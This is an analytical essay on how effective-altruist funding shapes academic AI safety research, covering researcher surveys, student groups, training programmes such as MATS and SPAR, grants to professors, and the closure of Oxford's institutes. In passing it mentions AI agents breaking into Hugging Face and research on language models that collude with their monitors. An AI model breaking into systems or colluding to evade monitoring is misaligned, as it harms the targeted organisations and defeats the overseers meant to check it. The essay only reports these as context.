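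One critic, who had started the alignment survey and given up, expected it to attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of its respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for over a year, which partly addresses the complaint about seniority. But the survey recruited on the two forums where rationalists and effective altruists gather, so it would miss professors who read neither, and a survey of academics would need to count them. Of the two dozen organisations that respondents named as their employers or programmes, only about four were universities or parts of one.

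### Effective altruists disagree about AI

Effective altruists surveyed by AE Studio, all of whom spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause, were divided on the importance of AI. About 35 per cent disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and 30 per cent agreed. About 45 per cent disagreed that such causes should be its main focus, and 25 per cent agreed. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that other members would put AI risk first.

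Staff of Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, replied that this was overstated. In their larger samples, which included more than 500 employees of EA organisations and more than 800 people working directly on a cause, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest. They thought members were divided, with the most engaged favouring longtermist causes.

Part of the gap comes from the wording. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and respondents could call every cause promising. Rethink Priorities asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, which forces some ranking. AE Studio accepted that the second question was a better guide to action.

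The sampling probably matters as much. AE Studio had a separate survey for people who did technical alignment work, so it meant its EA survey for members who did not. This left out many of the effective altruists who cared most about AI, and AE Studio found the rest lukewarm. It said that its main results held up however it filtered the data, but filtering can't correct for people who never took the survey.

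*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports the newest figures, based on about 1,850 members who rated the causes. AI risk and global health tied for first place, and about 70 per cent put each at or near the top. AI risk was the single top priority for 35 per cent and global health for 30 per cent. When asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to helping people alive now. Less engaged members gave 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to helping people alive now.

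Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of a member's priorities. Spending time in the movement may persuade people to care about AI, or people who already care about AI may become highly engaged because so many of the movement's jobs are in that field. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, and how far EA explains anyone's career depends heavily on which is right.

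Members of the effective altruism community were split over longtermism, and those who agreed with it tended to rate AI risk highly. One reader objected that many members expect dangerous AI within ten years and don't need to appeal to future generations to justify their concern. Pedersen and Moss's team replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category. But the survey had labelled that category "including global catastrophic risks", so people worried only about those alive today would also have given to it. The survey therefore doesn't show whether members' support for AI safety rests on longtermism or on concern for living people alone.

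Rethink Priorities' EA Survey doesn't show how many effective altruists are academics. *EA Survey 2020* had 2,166 valid responses, 69 per cent of them from non-students, who were spread about evenly over business, charities, government and think tanks. In 2024, 18.5 per cent of respondents gave research as their main strategy for having an impact, but that includes researchers in companies and think tanks, and those working on other causes, such as malaria or chicken welfare.

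Even so, the figure allows a rough comparison. The highest estimate of EA's membership in 2019 was 10,000, and 18.5 per cent of that is 1,850 researchers in all subjects. The London team invited people from a list of 165,226 authors. If 3.4 per cent of everyone on that list worried most about existential risk, that would be about 5,600 people. The movement has probably grown since 2019, and people who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, so the true ratio could be quite different. But unless both errors are large, most AI researchers whose greatest worry is extinction are not effective altruists.

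### What papers reveal about their authors

Studying published papers avoids the problem of who replies to surveys. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, then added 117 by following citations from influential ones. They excluded papers that were off topic or too specialised, or that gave no clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation, which left 383.

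The most common risk the papers addressed was noise and outliers, meaning odd or corrupted data that throws a system off. It was followed by lack of monitoring, badly specified aims, lack of control, unsafe exploration (a learning system trying something dangerous), adversarial attacks, and changes in the data a system receives. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers closest to Bostrom's worries, such as work on designing an agent that lets people correct it.

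Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and that many people in it have nothing to do with EA. This is very likely true, but their method favours this conclusion. Their search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is the ordinary word for a program that copes with noisy data. They also left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

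*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety treats harm to Black communities, covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds catastrophic risk almost absent. Interpretability made up 34.9 per cent, attacks on models to find their weaknesses 19.3 per cent, and training models to behave as intended 18.2 per cent.

These numbers are better evidence of what safety researchers work on than of why they do it. Interpretability was also among the directions considered most promising by the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, who came from forums where worry about human extinction is common. A doctoral student who fears extinction might write nearly the same paper as one who wants to know why a medical program misreads X-rays.

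A paper's introduction is written partly for reviewers, so it may not reveal why the research was done. An author worried about extinction may mention self-driving cars instead, expecting reviewers to find talk of extinction embarrassing. Now that safety is fashionable, a researcher who has always worked on noisy data may add a sentence about it. Coauthors may also have different motives for pursuing the same stated aim.

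A paper's stated aim is decent evidence of which reasons a field accepts in public, but poor evidence of whether the author has read Toby Ord, belongs to an EA group or would switch to malaria work if the calculations favored it. Funding ties are easier to trace, because many papers list their funders in the acknowledgements. Someone could count the safety papers that thank Open Philanthropy or its successor and compare them with the rest, though a grant wouldn't show that the author shared the donor's reasons.

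### What a decisive study would ask

A better study would begin with a list of academics who had published on AI safety, taken from papers and university pages rather than forums. It would also need a comparison group of AI researchers who work on other topics. Like AI Impacts, it should pay participants and keep the invitation vague, since strong feelings for or against effective altruism might otherwise lead people to reply.

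The small number of academic AI safety researchers limits how precisely a survey can measure their motives. If there are 1,000 of them, a survey would need about 280 replies to estimate the share with an EA motive to within five percentage points. At the 10 per cent response rate of Field's survey, it would get 100, and a true share of 50 per cent could easily come out as 41 or 59. Selective replying would cause a larger error: if a fifth of the researchers had an EA motive and were twice as likely to reply as the others, the survey would put the share at a third.

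A survey would have to ask separately whether a researcher calls herself an effective altruist, how she first heard of AI safety, who has funded her, and why she works on the subject. The first three are matters of fact, and grant records can be used to check her funding. Her reasons are harder to establish. The survey could ask whether she would see a reason to change fields if malaria research would save ten times as many lives for the same money. An effective altruist should say yes, but someone who works on AI safety because she helped build AI, or because AI frightens her, may well say no.

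Because people misjudge their own reasons, a survey would do better to have researchers choose between imaginary projects than to ask about their motives directly. The projects in each pair could differ in how interesting they are, how much they would help the researcher's career, how many people they would save and whether those people have been born yet. A dozen such choices could give an estimate of how much each factor matters to a researcher, without the survey mentioning effective altruism.

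Surveys of researchers' motives would not show what a researcher would have done if the effective altruism movement had never existed. To estimate that, a funder could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, and check how many in each group still worked on AI safety five years later. It should also ask doctoral students why they entered the field, first when they start, before they have had time to simplify their account, and again when they finish.

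## How students and young researchers enter the field

A first-year doctoral student working on AI safety may well have come to the field through a campus club, an online course or a summer programme. Donors linked to effective altruism pay for many of these, making them one of the main ways the movement reaches future academics.

A computer science student who reads about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face might wonder whether she could do anything useful. She could join a student group, take a reading course, talk to a careers adviser, spend three months on a mentored research project, and then start a doctorate or take a job, all without having to consider herself an effective altruist. Few people take all of these steps, and fewer take them in that order.

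### Student groups

Some universities have two kinds of club a student might try. Effective altruism groups discuss how to do the most good, so they may cover AI at one meeting and malaria or factory farming at another. AI safety groups discuss only AI, and some of the best known, at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, began by reading papers together.

Open Philanthropy used to fund both EA groups and AI safety groups. At the end of 2024 it handed responsibility for the EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In July 2025 it handed the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded a year earlier to bring talented people into the field (Covarrubias and Topaz, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, 2025). Kairos's Pathfinder programme pays a group's expenses and gives each organiser an experienced organiser as a mentor. Kairos (2026) reports that the programme has grown from 15 organisers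 a semester to more than 100, and that Kairos has just raised $50 million for two years of work from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its staff look for students who could start new ones, try to persuade them, and offer to do some of the organising. Its targets include Duke, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania.

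For a while, organisers were also paid quite well. Undergraduates running groups part-time typically got the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates when it reorganised the programme, though graduate students could still get stipends. Student societies rarely pay their organisers, and Open Philanthropy thought that students who already had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend their wages.

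Two commenters disagreed with the announcement. One pointed out that students who need a part-time job can't afford to volunteer, and that organising a group helps people get jobs in a competitive field. The other thought it odd for a club that teaches cost-effectiveness to give up a cost-effective payment because outsiders found it strange. A third replied that a club's reputation is part of what makes it effective, which seems right. But a stipend for students with financial need would have answered the first objection without much harm to the club's reputation.

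University EA groups and AI safety groups separated for reasons beyond funding. Respondents to the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, a poll of leading figures in the movement, strongly agreed that top universities should have separate EA and AI groups, and that AI safety work should include many people who are not interested in EA. A separate AI safety group can recruit students who worry about AI but have no interest in giving a tenth of their income to charity. It can also cover more technical material, and it doesn't have to answer questions about EA's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried. Separation helps the EA group too, because its organisers would find it hard to give malaria a fair hearing if people judged the group by how many AI researchers it produced.

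One drawback of this separation is that a student in an AI safety group may never ask whether AI is the best use of her time, the question that led many effective altruists to the subject. She can therefore owe her career to EA funding without relying on EA's reasoning. Under the two-question test set out earlier, she would not have entered the field without EA, but she wouldn't leave if she rejected its premises.

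### Reading courses and career advice

A student whose university has no group can take a course online. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, which grew out of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. Participants read assigned texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*, a copy of a grant record, lists a £300,000 general support grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, after an earlier grant in 2022. The money came from the budget for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

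A student may also ask 80,000 Hours for career advice, which it gives free in one-to-one calls. Its largest recent grants in Open Philanthropy's list of awards, *80,000 Hours*, are $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $4.25 million a year earlier. 80,000 Hours also received $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. The organisation ranks the world's problems and puts AI first, so a student who came to AI safety out of fear may first hear there the argument that people should work where they can do the most good. An adviser could also use that argument to direct her to another problem that suited her skills better.

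Reading and advice are much easier to expand than research supervision. Anyone with some free time can discuss a paper, but a beginner needs someone who knows the field to tell her when her experiment doesn't work. As a result, many more people can start training in the field than can finish.

### Mentored research

The largest programme that offers such supervision is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which Kairos also runs. It received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8 per cent of applicants. Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weaker but that the number of good ones also rose.

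MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, is smaller and more intensive. It has run three fellowships a year since autumn 2026, and its winter 2027 fellowship lasts twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. Each fellow receives $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, and those on the technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing (MATS 2026). Transformer reports that a small, close-knit group of donors aligned with EA pays for much of this support and for ARENA, a course in the practical skills of alignment research.

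Transformer also reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Recent growth has been slower. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the sixth cohort had 1,184 applicants, the seventh 878, and the tenth, which ran in summer 2026, 2,210. Most of the twentyfold rise must have come early, when the programme was tiny, unless the two counts measure different things.

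About 120 of the 2,210 applicants (5.4 per cent) got offers. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria, and on the main technical track only the 600 or so applicants with the highest scores could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked the candidates themselves.

By MATS's count, 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, though people who win a place have usually decided on the field already. In a 2025 survey, the most common benefit alumni mentioned was greater research skill (32 mentions). But three benefits that help someone get hired had 75 mentions in total: a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Only 123 alumni replied, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

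### A doctorate or a job

Doctoral pay looks poor to someone who has just earned $6,400 a month for three months. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer, and a doctorate may take six years. Someone who expects human-level AI in two years won't want to spend six years qualifying to begin work.

People entering the field seem increasingly impatient to begin. Kairos used to expect the most promising people it supported to need one to three years to start doing useful work. It now expects five to nine months, because more of them are taking risks such as dropping out of university. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. That count could easily miss students who start doctorates in ordinary computer science departments,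 which is the outcome that matters most for academic research.

Fellowships are meant to make the doctorate more attractive. The Future of Life Institute, for example, helps pay for graduate students and postdocs who work on existential safety with professors in its network. A fellowship that belongs to the student gives her more freedom than a place on her supervisor's grant, because she can take the money to a different supervisor or a more unusual project. Fellowships can't do much about the pay gap between universities and companies, or about the six years a doctorate takes.

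The clearest figures on how many trainees choose a PhD cover only the fellows who stayed on at MATS for an extension in spring 2024. MATS found that 22 per cent of them were pursuing a PhD, 33 per cent were doing independent research, 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had no job yet. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one who did. The companies may well be hiring more fellows now.

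The MATS programme can also supplement an academic career. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, describes one former fellow in the first year of graduate school at Oxford who was continuing research from the programme. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project.

### What people credit afterwards

Open Philanthropy was funding many of these steps, so it wanted to know which ones mattered. In autumn 2020 it surveyed people who did longtermist work or were interested in it, including AI researchers and people in biosecurity and community-building. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. That response rate, about 90%, is much higher than that of any other survey discussed so far.

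The questionnaire measured influence in two main ways. Respondents first listed, in their own words, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important items. Later they said how much each of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Nearly all of these were connected with EA or the rationalist community.

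Open Philanthropy turned the answers about the list into points. An item earned 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same number for the matching level of hindrance. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item got the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. Open Philanthropy then multiplied each person's points by a confidential weight, its guess at how much good that person's career would do. A respondent with a weight of 100 who ticked "helped" added 300 points, while one with a weight of 10 who ticked "helped a lot" added 100.

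OpenAI scored very well with the weights and much less well without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to think highly of their employer.

The most consistently influential items across the measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the influence of all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone for 40 to 55 per cent. Rose, who ran the survey, had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the best were only about forty times as influential as the worst.

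This does not show that EA brought most of these people into their careers. Open Philanthropy picked them partly because they knew enough about EA to follow long questions about it. It found them through advisers, some of whom worked at organisations on the list. The survey was unlikely to include a professor who, like Yoshua Bengio, had come to AI safety through ChatGPT. It also included few people who had considered this kind of work and gone elsewhere, so it mostly covers success stories.

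The replies were also not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the respondents' field. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when people scored or chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered without one. Rose advised readers to more or less ignore its high ranking. Student and local groups ranked first or joint first in the open answers, but fourth or seventh with the list. Some people were probably saying which organisations they liked.

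Although respondents were chosen for their familiarity with EA, only 45 to 50 per cent of the 867 top factors they named in their open answers had a clear connection with EA or related communities. The rest were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people in 2023 and again asked for four influences without prompting. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team funded. University groups were named by 25 per cent, 80,000 Hours by 20 per cent, and the EA Global conferences and their regional versions by 12 per cent. Asking without a list is an improvement, but people who named a student group among their four influences might have chosen the same career without it.

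### What one more researcher costs

That last problem determines whether student programmes are good value. AI Safety Camp, in which newcomers form small teams to try out a research project, is one of the few programmes for which someone has tried to answer it. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives 7.9 per cent as the most reasonable estimate of the share of participants the camp turned into safety researchers. Some people who answered Arb's survey had moved towards the field but thought they were heading there before the camp began, and many others never answered. If the camp changed no one's career in either group, the rate falls to 4 people out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

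The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. A camp that spent $200,000 on 100 people would spend $2,000 on each. The cost per new researcher would be about $25,000 if 7.9 per cent of participants became researchers, and $125,000 if 1.6 per cent did.

Even a complete set of replies wouldn't settle the matter, because people can't observe what they would have done otherwise. Imagine a student group that costs $100,000 and has ten members who later become safety researchers for twenty years each. Its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, could be large or small:

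| Without the group | Years of research the group adds | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| None of the ten would have entered the field | 200 | $500 |
| Eight would have entered anyway | 40 | $2,500 |
| All ten would have entered, a year later | 10 | $10,000 |

The group, its budget and its alumni are the same in every row, but the cost varies by a factor of twenty. If the organisers reported only that ten members had become researchers, readers would naturally assume that the first row was correct.

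Competition for places makes the first row even less likely. When a member of the group wins one of the 120 places at MATS, someone else misses out. If that person would have been 90 per cent as good, the group has added only a tenth of a researcher, and the 200 years fall to 20, at a cost of $5,000 each. This reduction would be smaller if the field grew to take everyone who was good enough.

The group's budget leaves out most of the cost of research, which is the researchers' pay. At $100,000 a year each, an added year of research costs $100,500 in the first row and $110,000 in the last, a difference of less than 10%. So if a funder values a year of safety research at well over $110,000, student groups can be worth funding even if the funder is quite wrong about how much they add, provided they add something. Low recruiting costs shouldn't persuade a funder who doubts the value of the research.

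MATS could estimate its effect on borderline applicants by comparing those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, since its mentors rank applicants and put some on a waiting list. The comparison wouldn't show the effect on its strongest fellows, who might have succeeded without the program, but it would replace the most important assumption in the table with an observation.

### Weakly examined beliefs

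Students usually hear the case for AI safety from people who already accept it. The organiser of a reading group is often another student, and a member who has only skimmed the text may accept her conclusion without understanding the argument for it. Some political critics call this indoctrination. It can also harm research, because someone who has misunderstood why a problem matters may spend years working on the wrong one.

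The recruits are also young. On average, the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. This only weakly supports recruiting in schools, since people who regretted hearing of the ideas would mostly have been missing from the sample.

Later stages of selection only partly weed out poor reasoning. MATS gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems, and those on the empirical track may also take a coding test of three to five hours. These tests are sensible ways to find good researchers, but someone with very confused beliefs about extinction could pass both. Good mentors can correct such beliefs if they don't share them.

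Students now have recent events to go on as well as arguments. Kairos reports that many applicants trace their interest to events such as the Hugging Face break-in or the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Anyone can examine what the agents did at Hugging Face, whether or not they accept Bostrom's arguments. Effective altruism therefore probably explains less of applicants' interest this year than it did in 2020, even though its donors pay for more of their training. Student groups could still do more to test what their members believe, for instance by having each of them argue the opposite case for an evening.

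### The pull of the companies

Much of this training leads people away from universities. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the mentors at MATS, and a fellow who impresses one of them has a useful reference. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they need to be inside a company to work on the most advanced models, although some employees have little more access than academics do. When a promising student goes to a company, the university loses her research and the students she would have taught. Some of her results may also go unpublished, because companies review what their staff publish.

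But universities were losing computer scientists to industry without any help from effective altruists. Salaries explain much of that loss, and would continue to draw people away even if MATS closed. Some people who go from these programmes to companies would never have considered a doctorate, so universities haven't lost them. A donor who wants to do the most good should also be content for a student to join whichever employer lets her reduce the risk most, whether or not it is a university.

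Training programmes may soon matter less to universities. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists who can start and run organisations. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders, and its seven tracks now include policy and biosecurity. If more of the new funding goes to generalists, each dollar will produce fewer future academics.

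### Students before professors

The heavy focus on people at the start of their careers is also open to question. A first-year student may need a decade to become a supervisor, while a professor who changes direction can take on doctoral students the next year. Supervision already looks scarce, since MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

Students are easier to draw into the field, however, because they have less to give up. A professor's laboratory, reputation and staff salaries are tied to her current subject. Even Bengio took years to act on an argument he had understood. Money for professors comes through separate grants. Kairos now plans workshops for mid-career people too, but it treats the five to nine months as a reason to spend more on university groups.

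The nine-month figure describes how soon people start doing useful work, mostly in jobs outside universities. Becoming a professor takes much longer, so until today's recruits are senior enough to supervise, the number of doctoral places in AI safety will depend on academics who already have posts.

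## Grants to professors and university centres

Professors usually need funding before they can take on doctoral students. Their grants pay for student stipends, postdocs and computing. In AI safety, much of this money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown so fast that older figures mislead. Transformer, whose main funder it is, put its total for work on advanced AI since January 2024 at more than $205 million. The funder's own figures are much higher. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety research, security and field-building, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in the whole of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest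 for people looking for grants, added up the public entries in the funder's grants database and reached about $400 million for 2025, in 226 grants. (The digest counted two whole funds, which may be why its total is higher.)

Universities seem to get a small part of this. The four recipients that the update describes at some length are Resolution, a new alignment organisation ($160 million); the nonprofits Redwood Research (more than $70 million) and Epoch AI ($68 million); and a planned institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety ($10 million). None of them is a university. Founders Pledge, a smaller donor, lists five grants worth about $1.16 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), and only one of them, for $63,000, has a university among its hosts.

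### How a professor gets the money

The simplest form of funding is a grant for one person's work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the University of Illinois $80,000 for Ben Levinstein's research on alignment. Scott Aaronson, who once kept his distance from the subject, received $1.65 million over three years from May 2025 for work connecting AI safety to computational complexity theory, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record.

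Project grants for a small team fall in between. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a grant of $412,500 over two years for work on making AI agents safer and more reliable. If a doctoral student costs $80,000 a year in pay, fees and overheads, that supports two or three students for two years, but a doctorate can take six. A hundred such grants would use only about 4 per cent of $1 billion.

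Some of the money comes as gifts, which usually have fewer conditions than project grants. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin* records a gift of $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox.

Funders also publish requests for proposals on topics they want to support, and university grants offices pass these on to their staff. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* advertises Coefficient Giving grants, averaging around $300,000, for "capacity building", such as discussion groups, career advice and educational media. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* describes a session that introduced faculty to Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Ohio State researchers had already received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on systems that generalise badly, agents that act in unintended ways, and language models that collude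 with the programs monitoring them.

Computing makes up a growing share of costs. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to request more funding for computing and for higher salaries to compete for staff. A university can easily spend more on computing, but its pay scales may prevent it from matching outside salaries.

### Berkeley's centre

Stuart Russell already had research funding when effective altruists offered him money for a centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already committed. The centre he had in mind would cost $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and perhaps $7 million annually in later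 years.

Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. It knew of no other funder that would consider a substantial contribution in the near future. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was fierce and a decision was months away. He didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, so it probably would not have been founded in 2016 without this grant. Russell's views predated the grant, and Open Philanthropy chose him because he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic in the field.

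At the time, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs. It later renewed the original grant with $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice as much per year as before. The three grants total $17.7 million, about a ninth of what Resolution received at once.

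In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described the Center for Human-Compatible AI as part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory, funded by gifts from independent donors who share its objective. The centre is still running and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

### Two institutes at Oxford

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005, before effective altruism existed. Its initial funding was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin to Oxford, enough to pay a few people for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's history, describes early work on the ethics of human enhancement, partly funded by the European Union. The institute turned to AI in the early 2010s. Elon Musk became a donor, and 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential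 Risk Research Shuts Down* also lists the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute among the institute's funders. Open Philanthropy eventually became its biggest funder.

Grants did not keep the Future of Humanity Institute open. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring or raising funds. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Its staff had once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. University rules also made it too hard for the institute to accept a donor's offer to pay for wider forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic.

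Former member Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on the EA Forum that the institute repeatedly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. Its staff used Gmail when the university wanted Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. These offences were minor, but former assistant director Niel Bowerman described a deeper disagreement: the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough thinks the gap widened as the institute attracted money with fewer obligations. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young scholars, resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

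In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. The freeze began in 2020, so the scandal can't have caused it, though it surely didn't help. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, in Daily Nous, notes that the reasons for the freeze never became public. The fullest insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked there almost from the start and warns readers that the account isn't unbiased.

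The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre, opened at Oxford in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves to study the questions that matter most to people trying to do the most good. It held 20 workshops and published in good journals, and its economics trainees went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits Greaves's years in charge with creating a community of philosophers and economists interested in these questions.

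In November 2024 Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute as proof that a comparable body could survive the same faculty's bureaucracy, and attributed its survival to work that other academics could more easily understand. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its website gives the date but no reason, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere, so blaming the faculty, the funders or the staff would be a guess.

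Staff from both institutes continued their work elsewhere after the institutes closed. Tarsney, who shares the Texas gift, had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, and Toby Ord moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance. Berkeley's centre may have survived because it is part of a large computer science department and is led by a professor with a permanent post, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute's staff were on temporary contracts in a department that taught mostly other subjects. Three cases are too few to confirm this explanation.

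### What FTX's collapse did to academics

For part of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund looked like a rival to Open Philanthropy. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, and $160 million by September, according to the fund's website. The money went to many subjects besides AI.

When FTX went bankrupt that November, some researchers lost money they were counting on. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to give up his PhD. Students who lived on a single donor's money had no other income, unlike professors, who kept their salaries when they lost grants.

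Researchers who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, here from about mid-August 2022. Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that on 5 February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action if they didn't. FTX didn't mention the Future Fund by name, so academics couldn't be sure whether the request applied to them. Some also wondered whether they ought to keep money that might have come from fraud, whatever the law required.

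The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reports that the University of Toronto was preparing to return the grant, which was for a platform that collects academics' forecasts of research results. Two other Canadian universities wouldn't say what they would do, though Western University confirmed to The Logic that one of its professors had received $150,000. Nobody seems to have published a total for what academics repaid.

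In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of this kind of giving, Campos and Schiff conclude that a movement that relies on a few wealthy donors is exposed to those donors' risks, and that a broader base of support would make it more resilient.

### What a funder can change

Suppose ten laboratories have four doctoral students each, and two of the laboratories study catastrophic risks. If a donor worried about catastrophe pays for four more students in each of those two, the share of students working on catastrophic risks rises from a fifth (8 of 40) to a third (16 of 48), even though nobody has changed topic or opinion. The difference will grow as some of those students become professors.

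Funders can influence a field by choosing among existing projects, and there is good evidence that they do. Open Philanthropy said it backed Russell because he already shared its concerns. Aaronson turned to AI safety in 2022, well before his 2025 grant. Both can now train more people than they otherwise could. Campos and Schiff think Open Philanthropy's money, $330 million by 2023, had an enormous influence on the field in this way, and let the foundation express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels.

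Funders can also change what people propose. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI governance excludes work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, and tells applicants that knowing the broad outlook behind its grants will probably improve their odds. It adds that many strong applicants will disagree with most of its staff. A political scientist who studies how AI affects city councils can either look elsewhere for funding or look for a link to catastrophic risk. The planned mathematics institute is meant to change what its members work on. Other parts of Coefficient Giving fund other kinds of work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The upper figure is about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety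 this year.

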